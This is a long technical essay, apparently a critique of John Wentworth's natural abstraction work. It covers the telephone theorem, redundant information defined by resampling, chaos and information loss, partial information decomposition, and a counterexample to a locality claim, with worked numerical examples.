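The flip probabilities have a finite sum, about 0.645, so with probability 1 the bit flips only finitely many times and then stays fixed. Its final value matches the original 61% of the time and carries 0.034 bits of information about it. As in the earlier chain with shrinking flip probabilities, no exact constraint holds. Each message is a single bit, so no averaging is involved.

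A defender of the guess could object that the noise in this chain fades for no reason, since real air currents don't become gentler with distance from a toaster. A more reasonable version of the guess would cover only systems whose noise stays constant from link to link, where information can survive only through many parallel copies.

Trees of bits give this version some support. The lower bound by Evans and colleagues uses a weighted majority vote, and they found it "quite surprising" that such votes work right up to the threshold for the best possible method. So whenever any information survives, some of it is in an average. But an average leaves out the information in the arrangement of the bits. In an example from their paper, a majority vote picks the less likely value for the root, which would require four flips, while the other value requires only three.

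When each vertex of a tree can take more than two values, the leaves can carry information about the root even when the counts of each value among them carry none. Suppose that each vertex has one of q colours, and that each child copies its parent's colour with probability λ and otherwise picks a colour at random. (For two colours this is the earlier tree, with λ = 1 − 2ε.) If every vertex has d children, the Kesten–Stigum bound is the point where dλ² = 1. According to *Optimal Low degree hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (2025), the numbers of leaves of each colour allow some inference about the root above this bound, but linear estimators based on those numbers give no information about it below. *Reconstruction of symmetric Potts Models* (2008) proves that with five or more colours, the leaves still carry information about the root's colour in some cases below the bound.

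*Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) shows that, for a large enough number of colours, information survives whenever dλ > 1. On a binary tree, copying must then succeed more than 50% of the time, compared with 71% for bits. At λ = 0.6 (ε = 0.2), distant layers retain no information about a bit, but they do retain information about a colour if there are enough colours.

Colours survive better because descendants in separate branches that share one colour out of thousands have probably inherited it. In a very distant layer every colour is common, so this reasoning has to be applied family by family, working up towards the root. A count over the whole layer discards the family structure that this requires.

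*The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels* notes that information can also survive below the bound for bits, if flips in one direction are sufficiently more likely than flips in the other. The 2025 paper cites channels with λ = 0 that still allow inference about the root.

The family-by-family calculation combines independent evidence at every vertex and transforms the result nonlinearly before passing it up. One could call this a kind of nested averaging, but no single sum over the layer replaces it. A program that searched only for infinite averages would miss the information that survives in these trees.

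### How the qualification disappeared

The original post had a section on the loophole, but later summaries were less careful. In the September 2021 update, Wentworth wrote that all information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run, and that only deterministic constraints, meaning "quantities which are exactly equal between two parts of the system", can conserve it perfectly. The summary doesn't mention approximate constraints. In a comment under the update, Wentworth gave a formal statement in which the summaries of neighbouring layers are equal "with probability 1 in the limit". That wording includes the limit, but it can be read in the way that the strings disprove.

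The strings, the tree with ε = 0.1 and the chain with flip probabilities 1/(n+1)² all transmit information over long distances without exact constraints. A reader who had only these summaries would reasonably conclude that this is impossible.

The surviving information may also be harder to find than it seems. A local search that has to accept approximate constraints needs a tolerance, and no fixed tolerance is reliable. A program that accepts disagreement rates below 1% would, from step 99 on, accept both the chain with flip probabilities 1/(n+2) and the one with 1/(n+1)². In the limit, the first chain loses all its information, while the second keeps 0.034 bits. The outcome depends on the sum of all future flip probabilities, which can't be determined by comparing two neighbouring layers.

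Soares (2023), in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, objected to the post's claim that human abstractions are estimates of "deterministic (in the limit) constraints". Soares took the claim to imply that Wentworth could trace it back to the mathematics, but Soares could not find the connection. A comment on the review adds that the theorem applies only to the infinite case, and that its conclusion is not the limit of any sensible statement about finite cases. Wentworth replied that extending the results to finite approximations had been harder than expected.

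The comment is a fair criticism of the version with exact constraints, but too harsh on the repaired one. In the string example, the limit is a limit of sensible statements about finite layers, since the average of layer 10 already differs from its final value by only a few per cent of σ. The convergence proof also gives an error bound at every finite layer. But knowing the bound requires a model of the whole chain, because it depends on how much information the rest of the chain has yet to lose.

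## Whether the surviving summary is small

The telephone theorem guarantees that the posterior summaries of successive layers converge, but not that the surviving summary is small. Readers often take it to imply that distant parts of a large system interact only through a low-dimensional summary, meaning a short list of numbers, and Wentworth himself has cited it for this. In the AXRP interview, he used a water bottle to explain what he expects. The bottle contains something like a mole of particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a movable lid adds at most six more. He argued that only information that is conserved almost perfectly can travel far, and he added a premise that the theorem does not prove, that "most information presumably is not arbitrarily perfectly conserved".

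The telephone theorem implies nothing about the size of the surviving summary. Suppose M₀ is a million random bits and every later message is an exact copy. The posterior given any message puts all its probability on the true string, so the posteriors never change and the theorem holds, but the surviving summary is the entire original. Chan, Lang and Jenner made this point in 2023, noting that the theorem applies to chains that preserve everything. They also thought the symbol fₙ could mislead people into expecting a compact, interpretable quantity, when it stands for a whole conditional distribution.

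Adding noise doesn't guarantee a small summary either. A deck of cards in random order holds log₂ 52!, or about 225.6 bits. If a machine repeats one known shuffle forever, anyone can undo it, so all 225.6 bits survive. If the machine instead cuts the deck at a random place each time, it destroys the 5.7 bits that identify which card started on top. The other 219.9 bits survive because cuts preserve the deck's cyclic order, in which the top card follows the bottom one. Thorough random shuffling leaves no information about the original order. The telephone theorem holds in all three cases, so it doesn't imply that the surviving summary is small.

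"Low-dimensional" also needs a more careful definition than it usually gets. Alternating the digits of 0.471 and 0.823 gives 0.487213, a single number that encodes both. With unlimited precision, the same method can encode any finite list of real numbers in one, and the theorem allows such functions. Counting coordinates is therefore informative only if the summary has to vary smoothly with the data or has limited precision, and otherwise it is better to count bits.

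The one general bound comes from the data processing inequality, which implies that a message can't carry more information about M₀ than the smallest earlier layer can hold. If all the information leaving a room passes through a wire that can carry only 1,000 bits, nothing beyond the wire contains more than 1,000 bits about the room. The shells of air around a toaster have no such bottleneck, since each is larger than the last.

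### A gas that forgets nothing

Wentworth's gas in a sealed box has the same problem as the copied string. Treat the molecules as hard balls that obey Newton's laws and collide without friction, and let Mₙ be the position and velocity of every molecule at the nth moment. Each snapshot determines all later ones. It also determines all earlier ones, because the laws work equally well backwards. If fₙ is the rule that runs the nth snapshot back to time zero, then

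fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) = M₀.

This is a deterministic constraint in Wentworth's sense at every step. For a mole of gas, it has about 3.6 × 10²⁴ coordinates, six per molecule. The total energy is only one of countless functions of those coordinates, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer it over the others. Rounding M₀ to a fixed number of digits keeps the information finite but doesn't make the summary small, since later snapshots still determine the rounded value.

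Quantum mechanics doesn't automatically remove the difficulty. Filan, who accepts the many-worlds interpretation, told Wentworth in the interview that physical evolution is unitary on that view, so different initial states always lead to different later states. No information would then be lost.

Wentworth's answer relies on chaos. In *The Telephone Theorem* he wrote that chaotic collisions amplify quantum uncertainty. In the interview he estimated that each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction. At that rate, an error of a nanometre grows to about a metre in 30 collisions. He agreed that many chaotic systems never merge two states into one. He said the many-to-one step occurs between the system and a person's observations of it, because rulers and eyes have limited precision.

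The LessWrong post *a primer on chaos* explains this in terms of digits. An observer knows only the first few of the infinitely many digits in a ball's exact position. As the balls collide, later and later digits start to affect where they go. The observer's initial knowledge is still valid, but it is now about complicated combinations of digits. A comment under the post compares this knowledge to a compact blob in the space of possible states that stretches into ever finer threads. The blob keeps its volume, but knowing that the system is somewhere in the threads is useless for almost every purpose.

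The loss is easy to count in a standard toy model. A pointer moves one place to the right at each step along a row of random binary digits, endless in both directions. Moving the pointer back reverses the step exactly. An instrument reads only the ten digits to the right of the pointer. Successive readings share nine digits, readings five steps apart share five, and readings ten steps apart share none. All the digits are still in the row, but readings taken ten or more steps after the first contain no information about it.

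The readings in this model form a Markov chain because the digits are independent, but limited observations generally don't. Suppose a camera records only the position of a rolling ball. It takes two frames to reveal the ball's velocity, so an earlier frame helps to predict the next one even when the latest frame is known. The telephone theorem then doesn't apply to the sequence of single frames. Assuming limited precision can therefore remove the unwanted information but also violate the theorem's main assumption, that the variables form a Markov chain.

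Noise from outside the box avoids this problem if it is fresh at every step. The states of the gas then form a Markov chain that loses information. But adding the surroundings to the layers gives a larger reversible system, which loses no information. Filan made a version of this point, noting that the observer is also part of the physical world. He asked why, if chaos makes the balls so sensitive to their initial state, it doesn't give the observer an excellent measurement of that state. Wentworth replied that, empirically, people have very little information about the balls.

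Physicists disagree on how to explain the loss. Wolfson (2025), in *The Geometric Origin of Time's Arrow*, argues that irreversibility needs both of Wentworth's ingredients, chaos and quantum uncertainty. Quantum uncertainty spreads too slowly without chaos, and a chaotic system with no quantum uncertainty stays on a single path that enough precision could reverse. *Unpredictability, Information, and Chaos* instead attributes the difficulty of defining quantum chaos to an incompatibility between quantum and classical unpredictability, and proposes characterizing chaos by the unpredictability of open systems, which interact with their surroundings. Either account would be enough for Wentworth's practical purposes, since nobody can track every molecule in a box and its surroundings, but both add a premise that the theorem lacks.

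### How many quantities does chaos spare?

Even with that premise, the summary may be large. In an essay on chaos and abstraction, Wentworth wrote that reducing a mole of variables to a mole minus ten million would not help much. He thought the summaries found in practice were far smaller, but regarded their size as an empirical question.

The surviving summary of an ideal gas is small, with three quantities. The summary is much larger for a line of a thousand masses joined by ideal springs, which isn't chaotic and separately conserves the energy in each of its thousand patterns of vibration. Doubling the number of masses doubles the number of conserved quantities.

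*A primer on chaos* makes a claim that does not depend on how many quantities are conserved. It argues that, given slight uncertainty about the initial conditions, no prediction about the far future can do better than one based on the conserved quantities alone. For example, if a pressure pad on the billiard table releases extra balls when something hits it, the final energy depends on details that chaos makes unpredictable. The best available forecast is then a probability distribution computed from the conserved quantities. This is plausible for a system that evolves in time, but abstraction at a distance needs the claim to extend to parts separated in space, which the post lists as an open problem.

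### "Basically proven"

In 2021 Wentworth still treated the size of the summary as a separate question from the telephone theorem. When a reader of *The Telephone Theorem* asked how it was connected to gKPD, he answered that he hoped to find simple, common conditions that limit the dimension of long-range correlations. He suggested that the deterministic constraints might be few, or that a large flow of information in one direction might allow little flow in other directions.

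The second idea works for a single cell. If the cell can hold eight bits and uses all eight to pass on a message from the left, it can't also pass on an independent message from below. But a shell of a million such cells can still carry eight million bits outwards, so the limit on each cell doesn't by itself make the summary of a large region small.

In the February 2022 post that redefined abstractions as redundant information, Wentworth called the first part of the natural abstraction hypothesis "basically proven", provided that his proofs held up and the loopholes weren't critical. As he stated it, this part says that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away can be represented by a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. In the next sentence he listed the remaining work and noted that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary.

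That is a large exception, because without the part about dimension, the claim is only that some summary of the distant information exists, and the posterior always provides one. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected on these grounds in 2023, though they agreed, based on intuition and examples, that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances. The theorems left out low dimensionality, which was the substance of the claim.

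Wentworth conceded in reply that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had made too strong a claim. He explained that intuitions from physics had for a while led him to treat deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice. In hindsight he thought that he had not shown this in a way others could check, and that it was arguably false in general.

The claim about our universe could still be true. Wentworth's slides for a talk, also called *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, offer some numerical support. They list the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure how strongly variables move together along separate directions. The first is about 598,000, the second 121 and the third 0.19, so a single number would capture nearly all of the covariance in that example. But covariance measures only linear relationships, so it would miss how a variable that records whether two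 coin flips differ depends on those flips. One example also isn't enough to establish what most physical systems are like.

### Finite distances

A limit can also give a misleading idea of what matters nearby. If a fair bit flips with probability 0.001 at each step, all the information about its original value disappears in the limit. But 0.56 bits remain after 100 steps, enough to guess the original value correctly 91% of the time, and 0.013 bits remain after 1,000 steps.

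If one bit of a 1,000-bit message never flips and the other 999 each flip with probability 0.001 per step, the limiting summary is one bit long. But the message still carries about 562 bits of information about the original after 100 steps, and about 14 after 1,000 steps. As in the two-bit chain, the exact posterior summary at any finite distance has a separate value for every possible message, here 2¹⁰⁰⁰ values, which reduce to two only in the limit. A small limiting summary therefore doesn't imply a small summary at the finite distances used in practice.

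Chan, Lang and Jenner made the same objection using Wentworth's example of a gear. The gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases its effects before they reach another galaxy, and will have erased them everywhere by the heat death of the universe. Taken literally, the limit discards the rotation speed, which is the concept the theory was supposed to explain.

They suggested asking instead whether systems have distinct levels of abstraction or whether the levels blend gradually. One way to look for levels is to plot how much information remains at each distance and search for plateaus. For example, let M₀ contain 100 fast bits that each flip with probability 0.1 per step, ten slow bits that each flip with probability one in a million per step, and one bit that never flips.

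| Steps | Information about the fast bits | Information about the slow bits | Total information about M₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1 bits | 10.0 bits | 64.1 bits |
| 10 | 0.8 bits | 10.0 bits | 11.8 bits |
| 100 | 0.0 bits | 10.0 bits | 11.0 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0 bits | 9.9 bits | 10.9 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.0 bits | 9.2 bits | 10.2 bits |
| 100,000 | 0.0 bits | 5.6 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0 bits | 0.1 bits | 1.1 bits |

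Between 100 and 1,000 steps the total hardly changes. The same 11 bits are useful to an observer anywhere in that range, much as people at different places in a room can all use the gear's speed. The plateau exists because I chose flip rates that are far apart. If the rates were spread evenly between one in ten and one in a million, the total would decline steadily, without a plateau. The telephone theorem applies equally to both cases because it describes only the end of the table.

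### Soares and the finite number of windows

Soares's 2023 review raised the problem of infinite limits against another of Wentworth's results, which doesn't require a chain. It starts with an infinite collection of random variables, X = (X₁, X₂, …), and uses resampling: discard one variable's value and draw a new one given all the others. Let F(X) be the most detailed function of X that never changes when any single variable is resampled. Let f(X) be any function with finite entropy, and let Y₁, Y₂, … be any endless sequence of different variables from the collection. Wentworth's claim was that

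I( f(X); Yₖ, Yₖ₊₁, … | F(X) ) → 0 as k → ∞.

If someone knows everything that resampling conserves, variables far enough along the sequence provide almost no further information about any particular finite fact.

Soares first tried a sequence that repeats one variable forever. The tail of the sequence always contains that variable, so the variable's information never fades. Wentworth answered that the variables must all be different, so there must be infinitely many of them. Soares next found an infinite example in which the mutual information was not the limit of its values in finite versions of the same system, and Wentworth agreed. Soares, who had hoped to learn why "window" is a useful concept, protested that there are only finitely many windows.

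The review leaves the examples as an exercise. For one such example, suppose a town's fashion is equally likely to be tall or wide windows, and each window independently follows the fashion 90% of the time. If the town has infinitely many windows, the overall share of tall windows is 90% or 10%, and replacing one window never changes it. F(X) therefore determines the fashion. Once the fashion is known, the windows are independent, so the first window gives no further information about the rest.

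In a finite town, resampling one window at a time can turn any pattern of windows into any other. A function that never changes under resampling must therefore have the same value for every pattern, so F(X) carries no information about the pattern. With 100 windows, the first window shares 0.53 bits of information with the others even when F(X) is known. Adding more windows doesn't bring this number closer to zero, although it is zero in an infinite town.

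Soares didn't doubt that the theorem was true, and he thought that something like it could probably be repaired. But he considered the defect fatal to its usefulness as it stood. Physicists, he noted, often use equations that work well for finite approximations and ignore complaints about what happens at infinity, whereas Wentworth's result worked at infinity and gave nothing interesting for finite cases. (His separate objection to gKPD was that it assumes a short summary exists.)

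The town supports his criticism, but it also suggests a possible repair. In a large finite town, the fashion would survive an enormous number of resamplings before it changed. A useful finite theorem would have to describe how slowly such information fades, which a function that must be perfectly conserved can't do.

Wentworth admitted in reply that finite approximations had proved harder than he expected. He added that when he and Soares had their discussions, his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak, partly because of Soares's input. He doubted that this explained all of their disagreement. Wentworth and Lorell's later natural latents include explicit error terms.

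### One summary for each sender and direction

The size of the limiting summary also depends on the choice of M₀. If M₀ contains only one bit, the summary can't contain more than one bit about it, so a small summary is notable only if M₀ is large. For the same reversible gas and snapshots, the summary has three numbers if M₀ is one molecule's initial velocity and 3.6 × 10²⁴ if M₀ is the whole initial state.

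The choice of blankets also matters, as Filan's example of the house with two antennas showed. Wentworth also responded to that example by dropping the blankets and asking which regions share information. All the air in the path of the television signal contains *The Simpsons*, so the episode is an abstraction local to that cone of air, just as a gear's rotation is local to the gear.

Suppose instead that a house has 360 antennas, each beaming a different random bit along its own narrow path. Blankets drawn along any one path give a one-bit summary, while spheres around the whole house give a 360-bit summary. Observers on different paths would each need to remember only one bit about the house, but each would need a different bit.

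## Redundant information defined by resampling

The telephone theorem gives a separate summary for each choice of blankets, as in Filan's house with two antennas, and doesn't combine them. In February 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition that needs only a joint distribution over a set of variables, with no notion of distance. He started from the concept of a pencil. Someone who doesn't know that pencils have a graphite core can learn this from any one of many pencils and then apply it to the others. Such information is redundant, and Wentworth wanted one summary that would contain all of it.

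Such a summary can be large. For the house with 360 antennas, it must contain all 360 bits, because the new definition includes information that survives in any direction.

### The resampling process

Wentworth introduces the process with a collection of human genomes. We discard one genome and draw a replacement from its distribution given all the others. The replacement matches the others wherever they all agree. If 10% of them have a mutation, the replacement has it with a probability of about 10%. Any information about the discarded genome that the replacement reliably reproduces must also have been present in the others.

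For variables X₁, …, Xₙ with joint distribution P, the steps are:

1. Draw a starting state X⁰ from P.
2. Pick one variable at random and discard its value.
3. Draw a new value for it from P, given the current values of all the other variables.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. After t repetitions the state is Xᵗ.

The redundant information is I(X⁰; X^∞), the mutual information between the starting state and the long-run state. The matching summary is F(X⁰) = P(X^∞ | X⁰), the posterior summary of X⁰ with X^∞ as its target.

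Statisticians know this procedure as Gibbs sampling, though they usually resample the variables in a fixed order. Each step leaves the distribution P unchanged, so they use the procedure to sample from distributions that are hard to sample directly. They want a short mixing time, which is the number of steps until the state is nearly independent of its starting value. *Natural Abstractions* points out that redundant information corresponds to a long or even infinite mixing time.

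### A coin and its record

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and writes down the result without error. If either the coin's value or the record is discarded, it can be restored from the other. The starting value survives any number of resamplings, so there is 1 bit of redundant information.

Suppose the record is wrong 10% of the time, and we resample the coin, then the record, and so on. Each new value disagrees with the value it was drawn from 10% of the time, so the process is the same as the whispering line. The value drawn at step t has a correlation of 0.8ᵗ with the original record, which is 0.11 after ten steps and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 100. If we instead pick the variable to resample at random, the rate of loss halves, because half the picks repeat the last variable. In the limit, no information about the original record remains, so the redundant information is zero, even though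 the coin and the record share 0.53 bits. It would also be zero with an error rate of one in a million.

For two variables with finitely many values, the definition reproduces a quantity that, according to *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022), Gács and Körner introduced in 1973. It measures the most detailed value that two people can each compute from their own variable and always agree on, which is a deterministic constraint in Wentworth's sense. Resampling can't change this shared value, but it eventually erases everything else.

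*A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) shows that information can survive resampling only if the table of joint probabilities splits into separate blocks. A perfect record of a coin toss produces two blocks, heads with "H" and tails with "T". Any error puts some probability in the other two cells and joins the blocks. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) recounts the proof that using long sequences of tosses, and allowing a chance of disagreement that shrinks to zero, yields no more than exact agreement on a single pair.

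### A stick measured many times

Information is less affected by noise when many variables carry it. Suppose n people measure a stick of length L, each with an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Wentworth includes L among the variables, so each sweep resamples L given the measurements, then the measurements given the new L.

The new L lands about σ/√n from the average measurement, and the new average lands about σ/√n from the new L. These shifts are independent, so their variances add. After t sweeps the length has drifted by about

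σ√(2t/n).

With 10,000 measurements, the drift is 0.14σ after 100 sweeps and 14σ after a million. This calculation ignores any prior knowledge of the length. If stick lengths have a standard deviation of 10σ, the current L carries 6.1 bits of information about the original L after 100 sweeps and 0.1 bits after a million.

The amount of redundant information therefore depends on the order of the limits. If n goes to infinity first, the drift vanishes and the length is redundant. If t goes to infinity first, all information about the original length disappears. If t grows as n/2, the drift is σ regardless of the number of measurements. Wentworth pointed out that the order matters, but wrote that he would handle such subtleties "mainly by ignoring them and hoping a mathematician comes along". A year later, *Natural Abstractions* reported that no mathematician had yet taken up the problem.

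### Finite systems keep nothing

Suppose a system has a finite number K of configurations, and every combination of values has positive probability. A sweep resamples every variable once, in order. Each variable can take any of its values at its turn, so one sweep can lead from any configuration to any other. Let δ be the smallest probability of any such transition. After one sweep, each configuration has a probability of at least δ whatever the starting state, so a share Kδ of the total probability is the same for all starting states.

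Changing the starting state changes the probability of any event after s sweeps by at most (1 − Kδ)ˢ. This bound tends to zero as s grows, so the long-run state is independent of the starting state and the redundant information is exactly zero.

For continuous variables, *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) shows that the sampler can move between any two regions of positive probability if values that are possible separately are also possible together. *Extensions of the solidarity principle of the spectral gap for Gibbs samplers* (2026) proves that such a sampler also can't get stuck in a cycle. For two variables, *Trivial intersection of σ-fields and Gibbs sampling* (2009) gives more general conditions for the same conclusion.

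Wentworth knew that finite systems of this kind eventually lose all their information. He answered that the time this takes often grows exponentially with the number of variables, so large systems keep a lot of information for any practical number of steps. In the town from Soares's example, each window follows the local fashion with a probability of 90%. If the town has ten windows, resampling one window at a time switches it from one fashion to the other after about 2,000 steps on average. With 100 windows, the switch takes about 6 × 10²³ steps. Both towns have zero redundant information under the definition. A definition based on how long information lasts would distinguish them, but it would need a cutoff.

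### Infinite systems have no defined end state

Wentworth avoided this problem by letting the number of variables be infinite, but the resampling process then needs a new definition. We can't pick one of infinitely many variables with equal probability, and a sweep through all of them in order never ends. The individual values also keep changing, so X^∞ can't be the limit of the states. *Natural Abstractions* notes that it isn't clear in what sense anything converges. The companion overview suggests taking the limit of the distributions P(Xᵗ | X⁰) instead, if someone can show that limit exists.

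Resampling would be guaranteed to converge if each step picked variables with unequal probabilities, such as 1/2 for X₁, 1/4 for X₂, 1/8 for X₃ and so on. Resampling one variable replaces a forecast with its average over that variable, which is a projection. Repeatedly applying a weighted average of projections always converges to the projection onto whatever they all leave unchanged. So the forecast of any bounded function of Xᵗ, given X⁰, converges to the function's expected value given all the information that no single resampling can change. This information agrees with F in Soares's review, the most detailed function that resampling conserves.

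The repair does not limit the amount of redundant information. With infinitely many measurements of the stick, the average gives the length to infinitely many decimal places, so the redundant information is infinite.

### Dependence on the choice of variables

A system of 100 independent random bits has no redundant information. If we list every bit twice, we can restore each copy from the other after resampling, so all 100 bits become redundant, although only the system's description has changed. Real systems can contain many such local pairs, for example two neighbouring atoms that move together, and few of them are interesting abstractions.

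Wentworth's remedy is to resample several variables at once. Resampling two at a time can erase a bit that has only two copies, since both may be discarded together, but it can't erase a bit with three. In general, information survives if it has more exact copies than the number of variables resampled together. The companion overview leaves open how to choose that number.

A change of coordinates can have the opposite effect. In an example from *Natural Abstractions*, two particles on a line are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Each position reveals the sign of the other, so the sign is redundant. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* uses such a distribution, with both positions uniform between 0 and 1 or both uniform between −1 and 0, to illustrate a Gibbs sampler that never leaves the half where it starts, and the redundant information is exactly 1 bit.

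Physicists also describe the same two particles by their centre of mass and their separation. If the separation is 0.2, the centre can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 or from −0.9 to −0.1, and the two ranges are equally likely. Redrawing the centre therefore moves the pair to the other half about half the time, and the bit is lost. The redundant information is now zero, even though the centre and the separation still share 0.44 bits of mutual information. For instance, if the centre is close to zero, the separation must be small.

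### Does locality pick out the right variables?

Wentworth replied that the local, causal structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it up. Variables that mix the states of five patches of spacetime far from one another make little sense, and an agent's senses generally don't deliver such mixtures. He accepted that one can still describe each patch in different ways, but argued that these differences shouldn't matter as long as the process resamples small sets of variables together.

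A physicist who commented on the critique reported that several researchers take a similar approach to branches of the quantum wavefunction. They look for a decomposition that stays the same under any operation within a patch of space but not under operations that mix patches.

One of the three critics was tentatively sceptical. It is reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, and each of those variables involves all the particles. Many small changes of variables in overlapping neighbourhoods can also combine into one that involves the whole system. The critic also suspected that a change affecting fewer variables than the process resamples at once could still alter what is redundant.

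The two particles provide a test of Wentworth's reply. Suppose the line is divided into 20 cells, ten on each side of zero, and the description records which cells are occupied. This description is as local as one could ask for. Suppose also that the particles are identical, no cell can hold more than one, and all 90 possible arrangements are equally likely.

| Cells resampled at once | What resampling can change | Redundant information |
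|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because the other 19 cells show whether a particle is missing | 6.5 bits |
| 2 or 3 | Positions within one half of the line | 1 bit |
| 4 or more | Everything | 0 bits |

Resampling two or three cells at a time gives the answer that seems right, but only someone who already knew the answer would have chosen those numbers. So locality narrows down the variables but doesn't determine the amount of redundant information. If one measures redundancy by how long information lasts, how the cells are grouped can matter even when the number resampled at a time is fixed. *Extensions of the solidarity principle of the spectral gap for Gibbs samplers* gives an example in which the sampler converges at a geometric rate with one choice of blocks but not with another choice of the same size.

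A reader commenting on the 2022 post pointed out a related difficulty with Wentworth's pencil example. If each variable is already a whole pencil, resampling will keep producing pencils. But choosing those variables means dividing the world into pencils first, and the concept of a pencil was supposed to come out of the theory.

### Redundancy about a target

Wentworth later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was also interested in a relative version, the amount of information that several variables redundantly share about a separate target. Information theorists had worked on this problem for over a decade under the name partial information decomposition. In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), Williams and Beer divided the information that two sources carry about a target into three parts: redundant information, which either source provides; unique information,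 which only one provides; and synergy, which requires both. If both sources are copies of the target, their information is fully redundant. If the target records whether two coin flips differ, the flips provide only synergy.

To measure redundancy, Williams and Beer took each value of the target, found the source that provides the least information about it, and averaged these minimum amounts. For example, let two bits be 00, 01 or 11 with equal probability, and let the target be the pair. Whatever the pair is, the less informative bit reduces three possibilities to two, which provides log₂(3/2) = 0.585 bits of information. Their measure therefore gives 0.585 bits of redundancy.

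However, the measure compares only amounts of information. If the target is a pair of independent fair bits and each source is one of them, each source provides 1 bit about every outcome, so the measure reports 1 bit of redundancy even though the sources have nothing in common. *Intersection Information based on Common Randomness* (2013) avoids this by counting only what each source determines exactly, as Gács and Körner did. That measure gives zero in the example with three pairs. It also gives zero whenever all combinations of sources and target are possible, a weakness it shares with resampling.

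In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on a replacement. This is partly because several attractive requirements conflict. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no measure can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms, keep every part non-negative, and also make the redundancy about a copied pair equal the mutual information between its two members.

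Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, found a conflict among more basic requirements. No decomposition can have parts that are all non-negative, add up properly when the target has two components, and stay the same when the values are relabeled. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two three-source systems whose parts are identical but whose total information differs.

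According to *Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth set this work aside because it deals with small systems, where he didn't expect any definition of redundancy to have the properties he wanted. Larger systems have the same conflicts, since Matthias and colleagues show that the 2014 impossibility holds for every fixed number of sources from three upwards. The number of parts also grows quickly. Five sources produce 7,579 parts, and ordinary mutual information supplies only 31 equations to determine them. But Wentworth needs only the redundant part, and an approximation that improves as the system grows would be enough.

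His own proposal was the finite variant of the telephone theorem. This variant removes n variables one at a time, starting with the most informative, to find a point where removing any one of the remaining variables would lose at most H(Y)/n bits about the target Y.

The method handles noise much better than resampling does. Suppose Y is a fair bit and ten people record it, each with a 10% chance of error. Together the records carry 0.997 bits about Y, and removing one loses only 0.002 bits. The method correctly counts the bit as redundant, whereas resampling the ten records would eventually erase it.

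The process can also separate redundant information from the rest. Suppose Y consists of two bits, and the variables include one copy of the first and 99 copies of the second. Once the process removes the only copy of the first bit, the information about Y stays at 1 bit until the last copy of the second is gone. If Y is instead the parity of 1,000 coin flips (whether the number of heads is odd), removing one flip eliminates all the information about Y, leaving none for the rest of the process.

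Duplicated variables are still a problem. If Y consists of 500 random bits and each appears twice among 1,000 variables, the first removal loses no information, so there is a plateau at the start that contains all 500 bits. The method also needs someone to supply Y, whereas resampling was attractive partly because it required only the system itself.

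## Two claims built on resampling

Wentworth's February 2022 post used the resampling definition to argue for two claims. The locality claim is that if a system's parts interact directly only with their neighbours, this still holds given the system's conserved information. The telephone claim is that the conserved information includes every summary from the telephone theorem, for any choice of blankets. Wentworth derived the telephone claim from the locality claim. The locality claim is false as he stated it, but another argument for the telephone claim doesn't need it.

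### Does a local system stay local?

In a gear, each chunk of metal pushes directly only on the chunks that touch it. Wentworth expected the small vibrations that remain after accounting for the gear's rotation to be local in the same way. If so, someone who knows the rotation can study the details of one chunk by looking only at the chunks around it. He considered locality the main tool people have for reasoning about a world with so many variables.

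The exact claim uses a graph whose links join variables that interact directly. A distribution is local on the graph if it is a product of terms, each involving only variables that are all linked to one another. The neighbours of any variable then form a Markov blanket around it. Wentworth claimed that if the original distribution P(X) is local on a graph, then so is P(X^∞ | X⁰), the distribution of the long-run state given the starting state.

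His sketch combines three facts:

1. After enough resampling, the distribution given X⁰ settles down, and redrawing one more variable no longer changes it. Wentworth did not prove this, but expected the standard proofs for Gibbs sampling to carry over.
2. A variable's new value depends only on the current values of its neighbours, because the original distribution is local.
3. The new value depends on X⁰ only through the current values of the other variables, because the process keeps no other record of its past.

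It follows that, in the long run,

P(Xᵢ | X⁰, all other variables) = P(Xᵢ | X⁰, neighbours of Xᵢ).

Wentworth then cited the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which turns a statement of this kind about every variable into a product over the graph.

About a year later, Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the sketch was incorrect and that the theorem itself might be wrong. *Natural Abstractions* reports this without describing the error.

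The last step has at least one serious problem, which is that in a finite system the Hammersley–Clifford theorem applies only when the locality claim is trivial. The theorem requires every combination of values to be possible. A finite system in which every combination is possible conserves nothing, so its long-run distribution is the original one and the locality claim is trivially true. If a finite system conserves something, the starting state rules out some combinations, and the theorem doesn't apply.

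### A counterexample with twelve states

The claim can fail in such a case. Let S take the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and let A and B be pairs of bits that are independent given S. Within each row of this table, all combinations are equally likely.

| S | Possible values of A | Possible values of B | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 or 11 | 00 or 11 | 4 |
| 1 | 00, 01, 10 or 11 | 00 | 4 |
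| 2 | 11 | 00, 01, 10 or 11 | 4 |

The system has twelve states, each with probability 1/12. Its five variables are S, the two bits of A and the two bits of B. In the graph, the bits of A are linked to each other and to S, and so are the bits of B. No link joins A directly to B.

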